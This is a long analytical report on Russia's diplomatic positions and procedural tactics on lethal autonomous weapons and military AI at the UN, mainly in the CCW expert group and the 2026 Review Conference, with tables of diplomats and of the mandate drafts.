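# Russian diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons and AI at the United Nations

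## The forums, the foreign ministry and its diplomats

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition of them. Since 2014 governments have debated what to do about them at the United Nations in Geneva, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Many want a new binding agreement. Russia's foreign ministry has opposed one throughout, arguing that international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already covers these weapons.

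The ministry also handles AI in two other forums. The General Assembly in New York has voted on LAWS and on military AI, meaning any military use of artificial intelligence, whether or not it involves a weapon. UNESCO, the Paris-based UN agency for education, science and culture, works on civilian AI. The effect of a Russian objection depends almost entirely on the forum, because the three make decisions under different rules.

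### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. It now has 128 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. The convention itself prohibits no weapon. It contains general provisions and rules on joining, while the bans and restrictions are in protocols, which are binding agreements attached to the convention that each cover one kind of weapon. There are five protocols, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

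The three original protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. According to the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, states added a fourth on blinding lasers in 1995 and a fifth on explosive remnants of war in 2003, and tightened the mines protocol in 1996. States can therefore use the convention to make law for a new class of weapon, although they have not added a protocol in more than twenty years. Supporters of a LAWS protocol often cite the ban on blinding lasers because states adopted it before any army had fielded the weapon.

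Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a protocol on weapons that existing protocols do not cover. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. States can also take up proposals at the review conferences, which UNODA says meet every five years. At the 2026 conference, the second main committee was responsible for considering both new protocols and LAWS, according to a UN transcript of its discussions. A protocol adopted by a conference enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only the states that accept it.

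Adoption is the hard step in creating a new CCW protocol. Article 8 requires a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, and CCW states read this as consensus. In UN practice, consensus means that states adopt a text without a vote, provided none of them formally objects. A state that dislikes a text but can accept it stays silent, while a single objection blocks it. CCW states decide nearly everything else the same way, including the expert group's reports and its instructions for the next round.

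The consensus rule's legal force is open to doubt. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, points out that the conference's rules of procedure name no voting method and only refer back to Article 8. In 1995 the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised that earlier practice did not bind the conference and that it was free to choose another voting procedure. IFSH wants states to keep aiming for consensus but allow a majority to decide when it fails.

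They have not done so, reasonably enough, because a protocol adopted over the objections of the main military powers would bind none of them, and the CCW's chief attraction is that those powers take part. States that wanted full bans on anti-personnel mines and on cluster munitions instead went outside the CCW and wrote their own treaties, in what diplomats call the Ottawa and Oslo processes.

Russia could simply decline to join a LAWS protocol, but by objecting it can stop all other states from making one inside the CCW. That is why the consensus rule angers campaigners so much. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, complained of a "one-state forum" in which Russia had overridden nearly everyone else. Russia treats the rule as a condition of taking part. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the Russian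 Federation (2024) called the expert group the "optimal platform" for LAWS, provided that it works by consensus and has a mandate only to discuss.

### The talks since 2014

A mandate sets out what a group will work on, by when, and whether it may negotiate. The first mandates on LAWS were loose. CCW states held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and April 2016, with no required outcome beyond a better understanding of the subject, as PIR Center's *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) recounts. PIR Center is a Russian arms control think tank, and its chapter argues Russia's side of most questions, but it is a useful guide to the sequence of meetings.

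The 2016 meeting recommended a more formal process, and in December of that year the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any CCW party may attend, and delegations include diplomats, military officers, lawyers and sometimes engineers. The options under discussion included regulation, prohibition and taking no action.

Its best-known early product is a set of eleven guiding principles from 2019. One of them, cited in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026), holds that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because they cannot hand it to a machine. The principles are not a treaty, and agreement on them did not settle whether there should be one.

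That dispute recurred over the wording of each new mandate. Russia wanted the group to hold discussions, while many other states wanted it to negotiate. Not all of those states supported a ban. PIR Center counts Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands among those that favoured negotiations but not what it calls radical prohibitions.

The wording of the mandate that ran to 2026 left the difference unresolved. The United Nations (2026) agenda for the group's last two sessions, in March and in August–September, defines the task as formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument is an agreed text, binding or not, so a delegation that wanted a treaty could say that it was drafting parts of one, and Russia could say that it was not. The wording presumably survived because both could accept it.

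In September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The Russian official Oleg Postnikov praised the result in an interview with the Russian news agency Interfax, *Олег Постников* (2026), and said the report includes the first working definition of LAWS. The report is not a legally binding treaty, as Kommersant's *Россия не поддержала запрет на оружие с ИИ* (2026) noted. It went to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, which postponed the question until 2028.

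### New York and Paris

The General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and then to the full Assembly. A majority carries it, so Russia cannot block a draft just by voting against it. Members can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs to put on record exactly which parts they reject. In November 2024, for example, Russia voted against a LAWS draft as a whole and also against ten individual paragraphs, as it explained in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

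Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, but the General Assembly can use them to request a report from the Secretary-General and schedule consultations, and the votes can show how isolated an objector is. They can also lead to a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, so a government that relies on consensus in Geneva has good reason to follow the General Assembly in New York closely. In 2013 three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote a few days later.

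Russia has repeatedly tried to steer the discussion back to Geneva. In December 2023 the Assembly asked governments for their views on LAWS, in a resolution that Russia voted against. Russia's submission in response called the CCW format "the best suited" for the issue. In his October 2026 interview with Interfax, Postnikov named the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body under the General Assembly, as the two proper places for talks on military AI. Like the GGE, the Commission aims to work by consensus. That is probably not a coincidence, although the reasons he gave were expertise and avoiding duplicate debates.

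UNESCO's General Conference, in which all member states sit, can by contrast adopt recommendations by a simple majority, so no single member can block one. A recommendation sets out principles and asks governments to apply them and report back, without creating treaty obligations. UNESCO can also adopt conventions, which need a two-thirds majority and bind the states that ratify them, but it chose a recommendation for the ethics of AI in 2021. Because a recommendation can pass without Russia's consent and commits a government to much less than a weapons protocol would, Russian conduct in Paris is weak evidence about Russian intentions in Geneva, and vice versa.

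### Who speaks for Russia

Russia's work on LAWS is centred in the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control in Moscow. Postnikov was its director in October 2026. Konstantin Vorontsov was a deputy director in November, when he set out the Russian position on the opening day of the Review Conference, as reported in RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). Autonomous weapons are only part of the department's work. In the same month as his interview on military AI, Postnikov told a UN audience that giving up nuclear weapons at once was unrealistic, according to Тюлюбаева (2026), in *В МИД РФ назвали нереалистичным немедленный отказ от ядерного оружия*. The daily work of the officials behind Russia's line on LAWS is the balance of forces with the United States and its allies.

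The foreign ministry also has permanent missions to the UN in Geneva and New York and a permanent delegation to UNESCO in Paris. They follow the meetings held between the big conferences, and the New York mission is Russia's base for votes in the General Assembly.

A foreign ministry official from Moscow heads the Russian delegation in each of four CCW participant lists (United Nations, 2014, 2019, 2023, 2025), with Geneva staff in support at the annual meetings. Vorontsov led the delegation in 2019, 2023 and 2025. Most other states put their Geneva ambassador in charge, though a State Department lawyer led the United States delegation in 2019 and 2023. A delegation run from the capital probably has less room to improvise, but it has people who know the subject well.

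The defence ministry plays a smaller and less visible part. It had three of the fourteen members of the Russian delegation to the CCW's annual meeting in 2014 and two of the sixteen at the GGE in 2019. The 2019 team also included officials from the industry and trade ministry and the arms-export service, and an academic from the Southern Federal University. The Russian list for the November 2023 annual meeting had nobody from the defence ministry, and the November 2025 list had one expert, Aleksandr Semiglazov, whose name also appears on the 2014 list. Annual meetings and expert sessions need different people, so these numbers are not evidence that the military's influence has declined.

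The defence ministry's influence is easier to see in the definition Russia has promoted. PIR Center traces the wording to a working paper on the Russian armed forces' concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia submitted to the GGE in 2023. It defines LAWS as unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out combat and support tasks without any operator involvement. The diplomats in Geneva have therefore been defending a definition from a military policy document. The paper was submitted in the name of the Russian Federation, and there is no public record of who in the defence ministry drafted the definition.

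Participant lists and press statements link five officials to the Russian position in Geneva. The lists indicate who led a delegation, but not necessarily who read out a given statement, and other Russian diplomats have certainly spoken on the subject.

| Date | Diplomat | Post as recorded | Forum and role | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Vladimir Yermakov | Foreign ministry, no post given | CCW annual meeting, head of delegation | United Nations list |
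| November 2014 | Andrey Malov | Senior counsellor, Geneva mission | CCW annual meeting, alternate head | United Nations list |
| March 2019 | Andrey Belousov | Deputy director, foreign ministry | GGE, head of delegation | United Nations list |
| August 2019 | Konstantin Vorontsov | Head of section, foreign ministry | GGE, head of delegation | United Nations list |
| November 2023 | Konstantin Vorontsov | Foreign ministry, no post given | CCW annual meeting, head of delegation | United Nations list |
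| November 2025 | Konstantin Vorontsov | Foreign ministry, no post given | CCW annual meeting, head of delegation | United Nations list |
| October 2026 | Oleg Postnikov | Director, department for non-proliferation and arms control | Interview before the Review Conference | Interfax |
| November 2026 | Konstantin Vorontsov | Deputy director, same department | Press statement on the Review Conference | RT |

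The Belousov of 2019 is a career diplomat and a different man from the economist Andrei Belousov, who became Russia's defence minister in 2024.

Much of the record has no person's name on it. The speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) and *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) list the Russian speaker only as "Russian Federation (Mr.)". The 2023 working paper and the two 2024 papers carry the name of the state, and the foreign ministry attributed its published explanation of the November 2024 vote to a "Representative of the Delegation".

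## Russia's argument that existing law is enough

Russia made its fullest case in a paper it submitted in 2024 in response to General Assembly resolution 78/241. In outline, Russia argues that LAWS are fully autonomous machines, unlike the automated weapons that armies already own, and that IHL applies to them in full. It also argues that each state reviews its own new weapons and chooses its own methods of human control, that the official who orders an attack is responsible for it, and that the machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If these claims are right, a new treaty would add little except restrictions on useful technology.

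Most of these steps also appear in Russian working papers from 2017 to 2021, but Russia changed its wording, especially on the definition.

### The definition

In its 2024 submission, Russia defines a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance here means munitions such as bombs and shells.

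Russia initially made a different argument. In its 2017 working paper, quoted at length in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, it called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion. Russia acknowledged precedents for banning a weapon in advance, as Thubron notes in *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, but considered LAWS too broad and too poorly understood a class for those precedents to help. Russia was not alone in its caution about definitions. Reaching Critical Will reported that most states at that year's meeting thought outlining a working definition was a good next step, and that some wanted it to centre on a weapon's "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets.

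The next paper, the Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), gave the defence ministry's definition of an autonomous weapons system as an example. It covered unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that performs military and support tasks under remote control, autonomously, or by a mix of the two. This was broad enough to include nearly every unmanned weapon, even an ordinary piloted drone. In a working paper of March 2019, Russia kept the structure of the sentence but replaced the references to remote control and the mix with "without any involvement of the operator". The new definition may not have covered any weapon in service.

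Russian papers were using the current wording by 2019, and its basic structure came from a definition the defence ministry was already using in 2018.

Russia explained openly in 2018 why it wanted a narrow definition. It wrote that if LAWS were weapons that identify a target and give the command to fire, the term would have to include highly automated systems that armies already use. It would also imply that humans should take those functions back from machines that sometimes perform them better. This is why Russia made it a condition in its 2024 submission that states not define LAWS "through functions only". The usual definition, as given by Blackburn (2026) in *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'*, is based only on functions.

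In 2018 and 2019 Russia also opposed any discussion of unmanned aerial vehicles under the heading of LAWS, arguing that they are just one case of highly automated systems. The 2021 and 2024 papers omit the sentence about drones but still reject treating any existing systems as a "special" category that needs immediate restrictions.

### A drone that picks its own target

An operator might launch an attack drone over a set area, where it finds and attacks a vehicle without human approval. The four Russian papers from 2018 to 2024 do not discuss such a case, so the conclusions below are this report's interpretation of them.

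| Clause of the definition | Does the drone fit? |
|---|---|
| "fully autonomous" | Arguable. It chooses the target alone, but a person chose the time and the area. |
| "unmanned technical means" | Yes. |
| "other than ordnance" | Yes, if it fires a missile and flies home. Probably not, if it is a loitering munition that blows itself up on the vehicle. |
| for combat and support missions | Yes. |
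| "without any involvement of the operator" | No, if launching it and setting the area count as involvement. Yes, if only involvement after launch counts and nobody intervenes. |

Read literally, the last clause excludes the drone, along with almost every other weapon, because someone always decides to launch. The looser reading includes some drones, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of the 2024 submission, where Russia wants operators to monitor LAWS continuously and to be able to abort a mission. A weapon that met that standard would have an operator involved and might no longer be a LAWS. Russia could answer that supervising a mission is different from carrying it out, but the text does not resolve this. The usual definition clearly covers the drone, whether or not it returns.

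The first objection to the Russian definition is that it leaves out weapons now in use. Kommersant reported that the head of Brazil's delegation told the Review Conference in November 2026 that these were not weapons of the future, and that the international community was late in writing rules for them. In 2017 Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, told Defense One that Russian companies seemed to be racing to develop the weapons that Russian diplomats did not want to discuss on the grounds that they did not exist. Others at that year's meeting pointed out that Kalashnikov was already marketing weapons with autonomous targeting.

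Russia replies that existing systems are lawful because automation lets them distinguish between targets and hit them accurately in fast-moving combat. In its view, a category that marks them for restriction would therefore penalise the more precise weapons. Russia also suspects that some states would sort weapons into "good" and "bad" according to their political preferences. This is a reasonable argument against banning such systems, but a much weaker one for keeping them off the agenda, since the experts could examine them and conclude that they are acceptable.

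### The existing rules and Article 36

Russia's central legal claim is that international humanitarian law covers any weapon, whatever its technology. In its 2024 submission, Russia says this law prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons systems indiscriminately, disproportionately, against civilians or without precautions to protect civilians. It also says that any damage must be in proportion to military necessity, and that the person who plans the operation must decide whether and how to use the weapons. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) concluded that existing regulation is "sufficient" and needs no modernising. Russia therefore opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

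Few governments dispute that IHL applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough. For example, it forbids an attack that a commander expects to cause excessive civilian harm, but it has no rule on how long a drone may search by itself before the commander's estimate of that harm is out of date. Russia partly conceded the practical case for more specific limits in 2021, when it wrote that limits on the tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make LAWS more predictable and so help with compliance. It wants each state to adopt those limits for itself as good practice, while the ICRC has asked for binding limits of much the same kind.

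Russia also argues in its 2021 and 2024 papers that "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" cannot be the only basis for prohibiting a weapon. The phrases come from the Martens clause, which Russia accepts as law. The clause protects people in war where no treaty rule does, and is named after a Russian diplomat of the 1890s.

Russia instead offers Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as the safeguard. The article obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Russia reported in 2019 that it checks prototypes at every stage of development and again once they are in service. It rejects a common mandatory procedure for these reviews, and correctly points out that Article 36 does not prescribe a method or require states to publish results. It would accept a voluntary exchange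 of best practice, within the limits of national security and trade secrets.

A state can honestly report that it reviewed a weapon and found it lawful, but other governments cannot tell how strict the review was. Article 36 also binds only the parties to the protocol, and neither the United States nor Israel is one. Russia responds to the limited membership by saying that more states should join and withdraw their reservations, which would be useful but would not make the reviews any less secret.

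### Human control and responsibility

Russia agrees that people must keep control of LAWS. In the 2024 submission it asks for weapons that let a human operator or an "upper-level control system" change their mode of operation or deactivate them. It does not specify that the upper-level system has to include a person. Everything else is for each state to decide, and control may take forms other than direct control. The submission lists eight means:

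1. greater reliability and fault tolerance
2. limits on the types of targets
3. limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use
4. timely intervention and deactivation
5. testing in a real operating environment
6. allowing only people who have mastered the procedures to manage the systems
7. control over the production of components and of the whole product
8. control over the "presorting and disposal" of components and of the whole product

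Only the fourth of the eight items requires that someone be able to act during the mission. Limits on targets, time and area do constrain the weapon, but a person sets them before launch. The other items concern design, testing, training, manufacture and disposal. In the drone example, a trained operator who set the area could claim at least two of the eight. Russia does not say how many a state needs.

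The objection is that control means very little if every state decides for itself what counts as control. Russia answered in 2018 that universal parameters could "hardly give practical results". This has some merit, because a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town do not need the same supervision. Russia can also argue that IHL still limits a state's choice, because a method of control that leads to indiscriminate attacks is unlawful whoever approved it. However, outsiders would probably learn that a method was unlawful only after such attacks had taken place.

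Many states want to fill the gap with a standard of "meaningful human control". Kommersant describes human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the choice of a target and in the attack on it, which is close to what Russia itself asks for. Russia has nonetheless become more opposed to the term. In 2017 it still accepted that the concept might be useful, according to Anna Nadibaidze, a political scientist who has studied its statements in Geneva. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could write criteria for how much control is "significant". By 2021 it was calling the concept generally irrelevant to law and likely to politicise the discussion, and it repeated this in 2024.

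Russia is right that the phrase "meaningful human control" is not in the Geneva Conventions or their protocols, but its supporters see such control as a condition for obeying the rules that are. In their appeal of August 2026, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross referred to the human judgement and control needed to comply with IHL, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*. The phrase's vagueness is not a decisive objection, since IHL already depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible". Begishev (2026), a Russian lawyer, drafted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that function without meaningful human control in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*. His draft gives some support to both sides, because it suggests that the rule does not exist yet, but he evidently saw no obstacle to putting it in a treaty.

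Russia is more definite about responsibility. It holds that states and individuals, including developers and manufacturers, answer for their decisions to develop and use LAWS. The official who assigns a system's mission and orders its use is responsible for that particular use, and must know how the system works. In 2018, Russia placed this responsibility on the person who "operates or programs" the system and orders its use. The shift towards the commanding official makes sense if there is no operator.

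Under this rule, there is always someone to hold responsible. Critics doubt that this is fair, or would survive in court, when the official could not foresee what the machine would do. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign delivered to the expert group in March, argued that real accountability requires meaningful human control, and that a key part of such control is the user's understanding of how the system functions. Russia's call for "adequate knowledge and skills" is nearly the same requirement, but Russia wants each state to ensure it is met, while the campaign wants it written into a treaty.

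### The claim that machines would spare civilians

The most attractive part of the Russian case is humanitarian. Machines do not get tired or frightened, so they might hit fewer civilians by mistake. Russia has become more confident about this. In 2019 it wrote that "potential" LAWS could outperform a human operator, and by 2024 it was calling it "common knowledge" that they can. The later claim is odd because in 2017 Russia said the main problem in discussing LAWS was that none existed.

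The evidence in the papers is thin. In 2018 Russia gave the example of guided bombs, which are more accurate than unguided ones against the same target. Somebody has already chosen that target, so the comparison is evidence for better aiming but little evidence for letting a machine choose. In 2019 Russia referred to presentations at an earlier session of the expert group but gave no figures. It also counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the human weaknesses that LAWS would remove, whereas opponents of these weapons would count a soldier's reluctance to fire as a protection for civilians.

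In *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako tests Russia's claim against the war in Ukraine. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 percent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured, and he concludes that Russian drone use has weakened compliance with international humanitarian law. He pays special attention to drones that operators steer through a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot break this link, so the operator can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment, yet Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians.

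This is stronger evidence about Russian conduct than about autonomy. People were flying the drones in his main example, and the casualty figures neither separate AI-assisted drones from others nor adjust for both armies' growing use of drones. A defender of LAWS could even argue that the humans were the problem. The record does undermine Russia's assurance that "faithful implementation" of existing law will address the concerns, because Russia's own forces are not implementing it faithfully. It is also awkward for campaigners, because an operator with full control can still commit a war crime.

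Russian officials sometimes make a weaker version of the claim that is much easier to defend. In April 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov told the UN Disarmament Commission that new military technology could improve compliance with IHL and also create additional risks, according to the text of his statement.

### Not yet, or not at all

In October 2026 Oleg Postnikov restated the position to Interfax. He said Russia did not support the efforts of "radically minded states" that wanted an immediate ban on LAWS, because international law applied in full and already contained a wide range of restrictions. He called additional prohibitions unfounded for now and added that the United States did not welcome restrictions either. An immediate ban is the easiest demand to reject, and he did not separately address the states that want negotiations but not a complete ban.

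Russia often qualifies its opposition with phrases like "for now." A month later Vorontsov said that Russia did not "at this moment" share the view that the time for restrictions had come, as RT reported, and both the 2021 and 2024 papers use the word "premature." But Russia is combining two different arguments. The first is that restrictions are premature, which implies that some future development could justify them, though Russia has not named one in these papers. The second is that IHL never needs adapting to the features of a weapon, which means that no development could justify restrictions. Russia's papers develop only the second argument, so the first is probably diplomatic politeness.

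### Why Russia holds this position

The simplest explanation for Russia's position is military interest. AI, robotics and autonomy are priorities in the modernisation of the Russian armed forces, according to Nadibaidze's 2022 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The defence ministry launched a military robotics plan in 2014, to run until 2025, and by 2017 it had at least ten research centres studying autonomy in warfare, according to the analyst Sam Bendett in Defense One. A state with such plans would want a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes the systems it fields, as Russia's does.

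Nadibaidze thinks this explanation is incomplete. If Russia believed it was behind the United States and China in military AI, she argues, it would have reason to want limits on its rivals, but it has never asked for any. She studied Russia's written papers and the audio recordings of its statements in Geneva from 2014 to March 2022, and concludes that Russia sees itself as a great power, wants a world with several centres of power, and wants the others to treat it as an equal. Her evidence includes its complaints about the "political preferences" of some states, its insistence that each state define human control for itself, and its call in the 2018 paper for "equitable geographical representation" among the experts.

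Her point about rivals is good but not conclusive. A country that is behind may expect to catch up, or may not trust its competitors to keep their promises. A government with purely military motives would also find the language of sovereignty useful. She presents identity as an addition to the strategic explanation and does not claim to have shown that it causes the policy. Her material ends just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and the war has surely strengthened the military motive.

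Comparing Russia with other opponents of binding rules helps a little in explaining its position. The United States and Israel also argue that existing law is enough, so a specifically Russian identity isn't needed to explain that view. But the United States favoured five years of work on a non-binding agreement going into the November 2026 conference, according to Kommersant's summary of a Reuters report (2026), whereas Russia had said in 2021 and 2024 that it was premature even to discuss negotiating rules of behaviour. A non-binding text would restrict the Russian army very little, so Russia's resistance looks more like an objection to other states setting standards for it, although it may also fear that non-binding rules will lead to a treaty.

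Bendett's more modest explanation, in 2017, was that the Russians themselves were unsure how AI would work on the battlefield. That fits Russia's 2017 paper, which stressed how little anyone knew, better than it fits the confident 2024 submission.

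## How Russia used the consensus rule in Geneva

Because any CCW party can block a decision, one delegation can shape a result long before anyone proposes a treaty. It can block the agenda, so that the meeting cannot formally start. It can withhold agreement on the mandate until its verbs are weak enough. On the last night of a session, it can object to single words in the report, when the other delegations would rather lose a phrase than the whole document. Russia has done all of these things, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside the United States.

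### Earlier rounds

The GGE had no power to negotiate when it first met in November 2017, so Russia had little to block. Russia conceded very little by joining the consensus on the eleven guiding principles of 2019. It already agreed with the principles that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject. The principle on human-machine interaction allows that interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, which is close to Russia's view that each state may choose its own means of control.

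The group then spent 2020 and 2021 on a framework for LAWS, but could not agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference. Its chair issued a summary instead, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. In December 2021 the conference renewed the group's mandate, asking it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with existing protocols as one example to draw on (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots had wanted negotiations, and said this mandate was "ambiguous" and fell "shockingly short" of what was needed. The United States also opposed a binding instrument at the time, so Russia was not solely responsible for the weak mandate.

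In March 2022, less than two weeks after beginning its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda of the expert group's first session that year, and delegates had to talk informally.

In November 2023 states, including Russia, agreed to move from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument", though the mandate left the instrument's legal nature open (United Nations, 2025). A year later, in the paper that called for a mandate limited to discussion, Russia also gave its best defence of the consensus rule, arguing that consensus decisions balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate national security interests".

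That defence covers decisions about weapons, but it is harder to apply to the annual meeting of November 2024, where Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers. Varella (2024) reported for Reaching Critical Will, in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, that states met informally instead. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will, its Ugandan president had taken the job on the understanding that the format would be short, and delegations skipped the general debate. This may have been meant to avoid another dispute over observers, since without a debate there was no speaking slot for them.

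### The expert group's report of September 2026

The elements of an instrument came from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that held this view, 66 of them CCW parties. Those 66 are just over half of the 128 parties, which would be enough if the CCW decided by majority vote.

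Russia had given some ground by then. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition is based on function, although Russia had insisted in 2024 that functions alone must not define these weapons. The concession was provisional, since the group worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. The words that would confine the definition to the CCW were still in square brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not settled.

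The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Citing diplomatic sources, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that a majority supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. On this evidence, the United States lobbied more than Russia. A senior diplomat said that the US position had hardened over six months, and two diplomats said that Washington had formally approached at least six governments about the draft. One of the two took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. The Russian mission did not comment.

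The group adopted its report on the Friday. The report kept a set of elements of an instrument, whose legal nature was still undecided, and "other possible measures", according to a United Nations transcript of the conference's preparatory committee. It also kept a definition of LAWS, which AFP called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026).

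The losses are harder to list. One of Le Poidevin's sources had warned that key provisions from several years of discussion could be dropped. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down" and blames both countries. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, so his judgements need discounting, but his reporting is the most detailed available on what followed. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis of the definition, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which is a fair question about any text that both Russia and Brazil could accept.

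### The dispute over observers

On 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the Seventh Review Conference, two smaller CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and one on mines, ended without even adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would consent only if the meetings limited when observers (organisations that attend without being parties) could speak. Russia's real target was the European Union, an observer since 1995.

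Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single segment at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole segment to stop if any state party alleged a breach. UN transcripts record the reason its representative gave, which was that the EU continued to "abuse its status as an observer" to politicise the discussion. The EU has often used its speaking time in recent years to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine.

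The complaint has some basis, because all 27 EU members are CCW parties and can speak for themselves, so an EU statement gives the same governments an extra turn. But Russia's conditions covered every observer, including campaign groups, and would have let one state silence all of them because of one speaker. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that it would "upend the powers" of the conference president, and the United Kingdom said that giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied that they had nothing to add. Panama and the United States also objected.

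On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). States got around the veto by meeting informally, but Russia kept out observers, including the EU, according to a Politico report cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russia had asked for observers to speak last, but they ended up largely absent from the room.

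The evidence that Russia planned all this to use up the time for LAWS is weak. Russia made similar demands in 2024, and again at two meetings in 2026 that had nothing to do with LAWS, which suggests that it really does resent the EU's speeches. The delay was also fairly short, as Pakistan was already telling the conference on Tuesday that it faced "one defining decision". The more lasting effect was on the public record, because the important drafting took place in closed meetings.

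### The mandate, draft by draft

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations before the conference opened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported their proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The wording then changed at least six times.

| Time | Wording under discussion | Source |
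|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Proposal by seven states |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Løvold |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Løvold |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption | Løvold |
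| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Løvold |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no mention of prohibitions and restrictions | Løvold |
| Adopted on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Løvold |

Løvold is the only source for the drafts between Friday night and 3:30, but other reporting supports the beginning and end of this sequence. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft on Friday under which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". This closely matches Løvold's description of the "framework protocol" text. Politico and the Associated Press also report that the final decision uses the verb "elaborate". Politico adds that the expert group must report back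 in 2028 and that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The agreement's purpose and name both became less ambitious as the talks went on. By Thursday evening, the proposed text would have had the new protocol mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". This was very close to Russia's legal argument, since a state that considers existing law sufficient can accept a document that restates it. On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" confused delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

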